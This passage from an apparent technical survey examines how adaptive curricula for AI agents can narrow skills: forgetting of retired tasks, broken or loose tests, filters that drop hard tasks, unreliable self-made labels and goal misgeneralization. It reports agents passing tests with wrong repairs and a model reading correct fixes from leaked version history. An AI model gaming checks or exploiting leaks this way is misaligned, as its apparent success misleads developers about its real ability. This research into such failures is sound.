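Held-out tasks usually cover the same skills as the profile, so even a large equal-compute test would miss losses in other skills. An agent could get better at refunds and address changes while getting worse at something the developer never measured. A curriculum can narrow training by giving no tasks to skills outside the profile, treating the evaluator's mistakes as the agent's weaknesses, removing hard tasks through quality checks, or concentrating practice on a few kinds of problem because it prefers mixed groups. Experiments have measured some of the resulting losses, while others are only plausible.

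### Skills with no entry in the profile

A skill that nobody measures has no success rate, so it has no gap and no learnability. The customer-service developer who measures three skills would write no tasks about explaining a refusal politely, however badly the agent did it. The missing skills are often hard to score. SENTINEL rejects failure modes in which the right response is only to explain a rule, because its evaluator checks the bank's database. Its exploration path targets neglected rules, but the same kind of check grades the resulting tasks.

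This narrowing matters more because an agent can get much worse at unmeasured skills while it trains on others. In one setting reported in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), a model that handles images and text practised five skills in sequence, and training changed its language-model component. Practising each skill raised accuracy on it by an average of 31.8 points, but by the end, average accuracy on eight benchmarks outside the five skills had fallen by 23.3 points.

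*Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization* (2026) reports that training on tool use lowered AIME 2024 mathematics scores with all four methods tested. One method lowered the score by 3.05 points, or about one problem.

In both cases the researchers chose the target skills themselves, so the results show that practice on some skills can damage others, but not that choosing the skills from a profile makes the damage worse. To test that directly, researchers could train one agent on tasks chosen from a profile and another on random tasks, then compare them on skills the profile leaves out.

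Targeted practice can also improve skills it doesn't target. *Skill2Env* (AllSpark Team, 2026) generated tool-use tasks from written guides to particular kinds of work. Fine-tuning a model on 1,500 high-scoring attempts at these tasks raised its scores on all seven benchmarks tested, and its average rose from 36.6 to 45.0. The benchmarks ranged from software repair to banking support, but all of them test agents that use tools, so a loss in, say, mathematics wouldn't show up.

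### Tasks the agent has already mastered

Some curricula, including SENTINEL, stop using a task once the agent has mastered it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, measured what happens to such tasks afterwards. They trained two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on 7,500 software repair tasks. When a model passed all eight attempts in a group, they retired the task for the rest of that model's training. By step 350, they had retired 44% of the tasks for the 4B model and 41% for the 9B model.

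Retirement leaves only the harder tasks, so the average reward falls even if the model is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore reported an adjusted reward that gives every retired task a perfect score of 1. If m of D tasks have retired and the mean reward on the rest is r, the adjusted reward is

(m + (D − m)r) / D.

At step 450, the 4B model had an adjusted reward of 0.614, with 48% of its tasks retired. Retired tasks were assumed to have perfect scores, which accounted for 0.48 of that figure. The model's mean reward on the remaining tasks was only 0.258.

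To check the assumption, the team took 300 retired tasks from each of three sources for each model. The model attempted every task four times at step 350 and again at step 500. The table shows the mean rewards.

| Source of tasks | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
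| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The 4B model lost 10 to 12 points on tasks it had mastered, while the 9B model lost about one point at most. Tasks retired after lucky passes don't explain the difference. A model with a true success rate of 80% on a task has a 17% chance of passing all eight attempts, but if many tasks had been retired this way, the scores at step 350 would have been well below 0.95.

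Part of the loss comes from badly formatted or cut-off output, which earns a reward of −1. On the R2E-Gym tasks, the number of such attempts rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Even if the 25 additional attempts would all have passed otherwise, they account for only about 4 of the 10 points lost.

The 4B model's results on held-out tasks also fell after step 250, although its adjusted training reward did not. A profile that treated retired tasks as permanently solved would have shown no gap. However, the experiment compares two model sizes, not training with and without retirement, so the 4B model might have declined somewhat even if it had kept practising the retired tasks.

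Liu and colleagues suggest replaying retired tasks to preserve what the model has learned, but there is little evidence that replay works. In Ding and Ye's school mathematics test, mixing random examples into each stage added only eight correct answers. Even without replay, though, retesting takes little compute. One attempt at each of 100 retired tasks would have measured the 4B model's success rate with a standard error of about 4 points, precise enough to detect a 10-point fall.

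*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proposes penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most for easier problems. The method identifies these parameters from examples of those problems, so it can't protect a skill the developer has no examples of.

### A weakness that came from the voters

Zeng and colleagues found GPT-4's apparent weakness on Chatbot Arena by applying EvalTree to users' votes. At each node of the capability tree, they ranked 64 models by Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses. They looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

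One such node covered ethical and inclusive communication in sensitive situations. Two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on it. Many of the requests in this node were for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that provided it over models that refused.

A stricter statistical test wouldn't have caught this, because such tests guard against chance and the voters had a consistent preference. A developer who trusted the profile would have generated more of these requests and trained the model towards the answers voters liked. If the model refused in some attempts and complied in others, the mixed groups would have given GRPO a training signal, and each update would have favoured compliance. The measured gap would then have closed, and the training would have looked successful. The false weakness was found in real votes, but the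 harm is inferred because nobody ran this training.

### Broken tasks and a gap that never closes

Other evaluator faults make a task impossible to pass. Suppose a developer wants a 90% success rate on each of three skills and divides the training budget in proportion to how far each skill's measured rate falls short of that target. All the tasks for two of the skills work, but 20% of those for the third are broken and can't be passed, so the measured rate on that skill can't exceed 80%. The table shows what happens as the agent improves equally on the working tasks for all three skills.

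| Success rate on working tasks | Measured rate, third skill | Gap, third skill | Gap, each other skill | Third skill's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 41% |
| 80% | 64% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 57% |
| 90% | 72% | 0.18 | 0 | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

As the agent improves, more of the budget goes to the skill with the broken tasks. In the last row, the agent passes every attempt at a working task and fails every attempt at a broken one. The whole budget then produces no mixed groups, and the gap stays at 0.10 however long training continues.

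Weighting by learnability avoids this only if the profile records a success rate for each task. Each broken task has a learnability of zero, but a skill with an average success rate of 80% has a learnability of 0.16. A developer can also check a sample of tasks by hand. A sample of 50 would estimate the broken share with a standard error of about 6 points. If the estimate were 20%, the developer could lower the target for the whole set from 90% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8).

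Real training sets contain many faults of this kind. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 software repair tasks that had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the correct fix. A language model with access to the fix and the tests wrote plausible but wrong repairs and ran the tests on them.

In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong repair passed. These tests hide weaknesses because the agent gets credit for work it hasn't done. In another 1,233 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the task description didn't mention, which can make a competent agent look weak. The team rewrote those descriptions and discarded most of the other faulty tasks, leaving 7,500.

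They also strengthened some of the loose tests. In a controlled comparison, the stricter tests improved the model's results on held-out tasks but lowered its apparent success on the training tasks, which made its capability profile look worse.

An agent can also pass a task by exploiting a leak. A 27-billion-parameter model passed 39 of 60 attempts (65%) when it could access the project's version history and the internet, but only 50% in a sealed environment. Liu and colleagues found that the model had used a leak in 19 of the 39 successes, usually by reading the correct fix from the history. A profile based on these attempts would understate how often the model fails to find the fix itself.

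### Keeping evaluator faults out of the diagnosis

*Skill2Env* separates evaluator faults from the agent's failures before diagnosing the agent. After each attempt, a validation agent compares the task's conditions and scores with the record of what happened. If the task was inconsistent or the evaluator made a mistake, the system repairs the task and excludes the faulty evidence from its diagnosis. The gains on seven benchmarks come from the whole system, so they don't show how much this step contributed. The validation agent is also a language model and could miss the same errors as the evaluator.

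*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes an agent that operates computers and a system for testing its evaluators. One test changes a successful result into a plausible but wrong one, which the evaluator should reject. Another produces the correct result in a different form, which the evaluator should accept. For example, if a task asks for a chart without saying where to put it, the evaluator should accept the chart on a new sheet or next to the data. These tests could catch evaluators that are too loose or too strict, but they wouldn't have helped with Chatbot Arena, where the problem was what the voters wanted.

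The team also treats low success on a skill with plenty of data as a sign that the tasks or environments are faulty. This avoids wasting the training budget on broken tasks, but a hard skill could produce the same pattern. If the developer discards the tasks without finding a fault, the agent may no longer be trained on a real weakness.

### Quality checks that remove hard tasks

Systems that generate tasks often have a language model attempt each one and discard the ones it fails. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of verification a "hidden curriculum selector", because a failed attempt may mean only that the task is hard.

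Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, all valid, and a filter keeps only those the model solves. If the model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones on its first attempt, hard tasks make up only 25% of those kept. With four independent attempts at each task, it would solve nearly all the easy tasks and 76% of the hard ones, and the hard share would be 43%. Extra attempts reduce the bias against hard tasks but don't remove it.

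Ping and colleagues designed GRADUS to salvage tasks that initially fail validation. It builds customer-service and similar tasks for an existing environment, such as an airline's booking system. One model writes a task and a reference solution, and a solving agent that can't see the solution attempts the task several times with feedback. The software replays both sets of actions and compares the results. If they differ, another model judges whether the error is in the task or the attempt, and the system revises the task or searches for a better solution. It accepts the task only when both solutions lead to the same result and pass programmed policy checks.

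Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, but 75% of those rescued in the second and 83% of those rescued in the third. A system that discarded every task that failed in the first round would have lost the rescued tasks, measurably narrowing its training data toward easier ones.

The effect on the trained agent is smaller. Ping and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data and tested it on telecom support. Trained on data produced without repeated attempts or repairs, the model solved 65% of the tasks. Adding parallel attempts raised this to 68%, feedback between attempts to 71%, and rescuing failed tasks to 75%. The last gain is about two standard errors if the reported variation comes from five test runs, and this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

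GRADUS also reduces the problem of unmeasured skills, because it uses the environment, rather than the agent's results, to decide what to cover. It lists each action's rules and possible outcomes and records which combinations its tasks have used. Without this record, success on ambiguous requests to an in-car assistant fell from 60% to 52%. The list still leaves out anything the environment's rules and code don't express, such as whether an explanation is clear.

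Rescued tasks need careful checking because hard tasks and faulty ones can look alike. Ping and colleagues also used GRADUS to build tests that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at most five of eight attempts. Two human reviewers judged that 87.5% of the airline tasks, 100% of the retail tasks and 90.5% of the in-car assistant tasks were correct, so automatic verification had missed some faulty ones.

### Self-made problems with unreliable answers

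Removing the outside check keeps more of the hard problems but makes their answers less reliable. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model against each other. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems and earns the highest reward when the other, the Solver, gives inconsistent answers. The Solver trains on these problems, using its own most common answer to each as the correct one.

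R-Zero rewards the Challenger for finding problems on which the Solver's answers disagree. On these problems, the Solver's most common answer, which serves as the label, is also least trustworthy. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the question writer improved. At 63%, more than a third of the labels are wrong, and the Solver loses reward for correct answers to those problems.

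R-Zero still improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning, so practice helped despite the unreliable labels. The gain in general reasoning shows that training on one subject can help with others. But the fall in label accuracy suggests that continuing the loop would eventually train the Solver mostly to repeat its own mistakes.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) proposes giving the Challenger human-written examples and mixing human problems into the Solver's practice. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small set of easy problems with known answers, then has the model label harder ones in stages. The model's labels became more accurate even as the problems got harder. With answers for 10% of the data, it did better than a model trained with GRPO on a fully labelled set. However, this method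 labels existing problems, while a system that writes its own may also produce problems with no correct answer.

### Practice on the most productive problems

A curriculum can concentrate on a few kinds of problem even when its labels are correct. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts at each algebra problem and 5% of its attempts at each geometry problem. Learnability is 0.25 for algebra and 0.0475 for geometry, so algebra gets 84% of the practice. If practicing algebra doesn't help with geometry, the two get equal shares only when the success rate on algebra reaches 95%.

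*Manifold Bandits* tested how the choice of problems affects what a model learns by training Qwen3 models on problems selected in several ways from a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Adaptive selection raised the share of mixed groups by roughly 40% over uniform sampling. Dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*, used only mixed groups by design.

More mixed groups didn't reliably improve test results. With the 8-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling did poorly on Chinese mathematics and science questions, which were rare or absent in the training data. The paper suggests this was partly because the software filled each batch with the first suitable problems it found and skipped the rest. Choosing individual problems by their expected signal did better on the rarer types but still gave too much practice to the common ones.

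The paper's remedy is its tree of task groups, built from the model's internal representations. The software moves down the tree separately for each place in a batch, so if several branches look equally useful, the batch will usually include problems from each. The method gave rare problem types more practice and did well on the science questions, but it trailed other methods on several English mathematics competitions.

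The authors suggest that the extra practice improved abilities their benchmarks barely measure, which they call an "evaluation deadzone". Practice on rare types may also have been less useful. A test designed for those types would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the type of problem matters. The researchers selected more training problems resembling those in AIME 2024, without training on the AIME problems. The share of mixed groups stayed about the same, but results on AIME-style competitions improved. Selecting for resemblance to all the benchmarks together improved results more broadly, including on Chinese mathematics. A curriculum can therefore change what a model is good at without any visible change in its training signal.

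### Reserving practice and testing elsewhere

*UI-Mate* limits concentration by dividing each batch into two parts. The base part follows the distribution of application types in the whole task collection. The adaptive part goes to types where the agent's recent success rate is clearly below its average, up to a maximum for each type. The software excludes types with many environment errors when identifying weaknesses, and returns unused adaptive budget to the base part.

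Suppose a batch has 100 tasks, 60 of them in the base part, and spreadsheets make up 5% of the collection. Spreadsheets then get about three tasks per batch even when the agent does well on them. If they become a weakness, the adaptive part can add at most 15 more, for a total of about 18. The base part maintains practice on every type in the collection, including those the agent has mastered, but it can't provide practice on a type that has no tasks.

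The trained agent solved 77.0% of the computer tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. That result reflects all of the agent's data and training methods, so it doesn't measure how much the reserve or the maximum contributed.

Held-out tasks from another source can reveal narrowing, though they don't prevent it. For example, EvalTree's advantage over untargeted generation was much smaller on Gupta and colleagues' benchmarks, whose formats differed from the diagnostic data, although the models and subjects also differed.

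The steering experiment used AIME 2024 to guide the choice of training problems, so AIME 2024 was no longer a held-out test. *Manifold Bandits* therefore recommends steering with one set of problems and reserving another for the final evaluation.

### When seeking failures broadens training

Uniform sampling can narrow an agent too, if important situations are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn the wrong goal because it works in nearly all their training levels. In one game, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so the mouse can do well by going to the corner and ignoring the cheese.

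Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels and each success earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, and ordinary training may stop before correcting such a small loss. But its regret is close to 1 in the levels where the cheese has moved. A method that selects levels with high regret should therefore find those levels and give the mouse more practice on them.

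Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both parts of this argument. If the rare levels make up at most a share ε of training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can come within ε of the best average reward. If an agent comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, then on any mix of levels its average reward is within ε of the best achievable on that mix. This guarantee assumes that training finds such an agent, which practical methods may not do.

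They tested the idea in three games, varying the share of rare levels from 0.001% to 10% and also trying 0% and 100%. They then evaluated each agent only on levels where the two goals call for different behaviour.

- **Cheese in the corner.** With uniform sampling, the mouse learned to follow the cheese only when about 10% of training levels had it elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
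- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to go to the dish instead. Uniform sampling needed about 1% of levels with the two apart.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test, where an agent that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting too many. Uniform sampling again needed about 10% of levels like those in the test.

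ACCEL, which edits promising levels, worked in all three games at every positive share tested when the researchers gave it the exact regret, but developers rarely know the exact regret. When ACCEL instead estimated regret from the agent's best result so far on each level, it did worse than uniform sampling in the third game, because good results are too uncommon in the rare levels.

The generator also has to be able to produce the rare levels, because level replay can't repeat a level that was never generated. ACCEL succeeded without any rare levels in the original training data, but only when its edits could create them. A language-model curriculum would similarly need a generator that can write unusual cases.

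The experiments don't cover learnability, which would probably help only if the agent sometimes succeeded in the rare levels.

The approach assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. Their evaluator detected exactly when the mouse reached the cheese. If the Chatbot Arena voters were the evaluator, refusals of toxic requests would look like high-regret failures, and choosing tasks for high regret would give the model more practice at complying with them.
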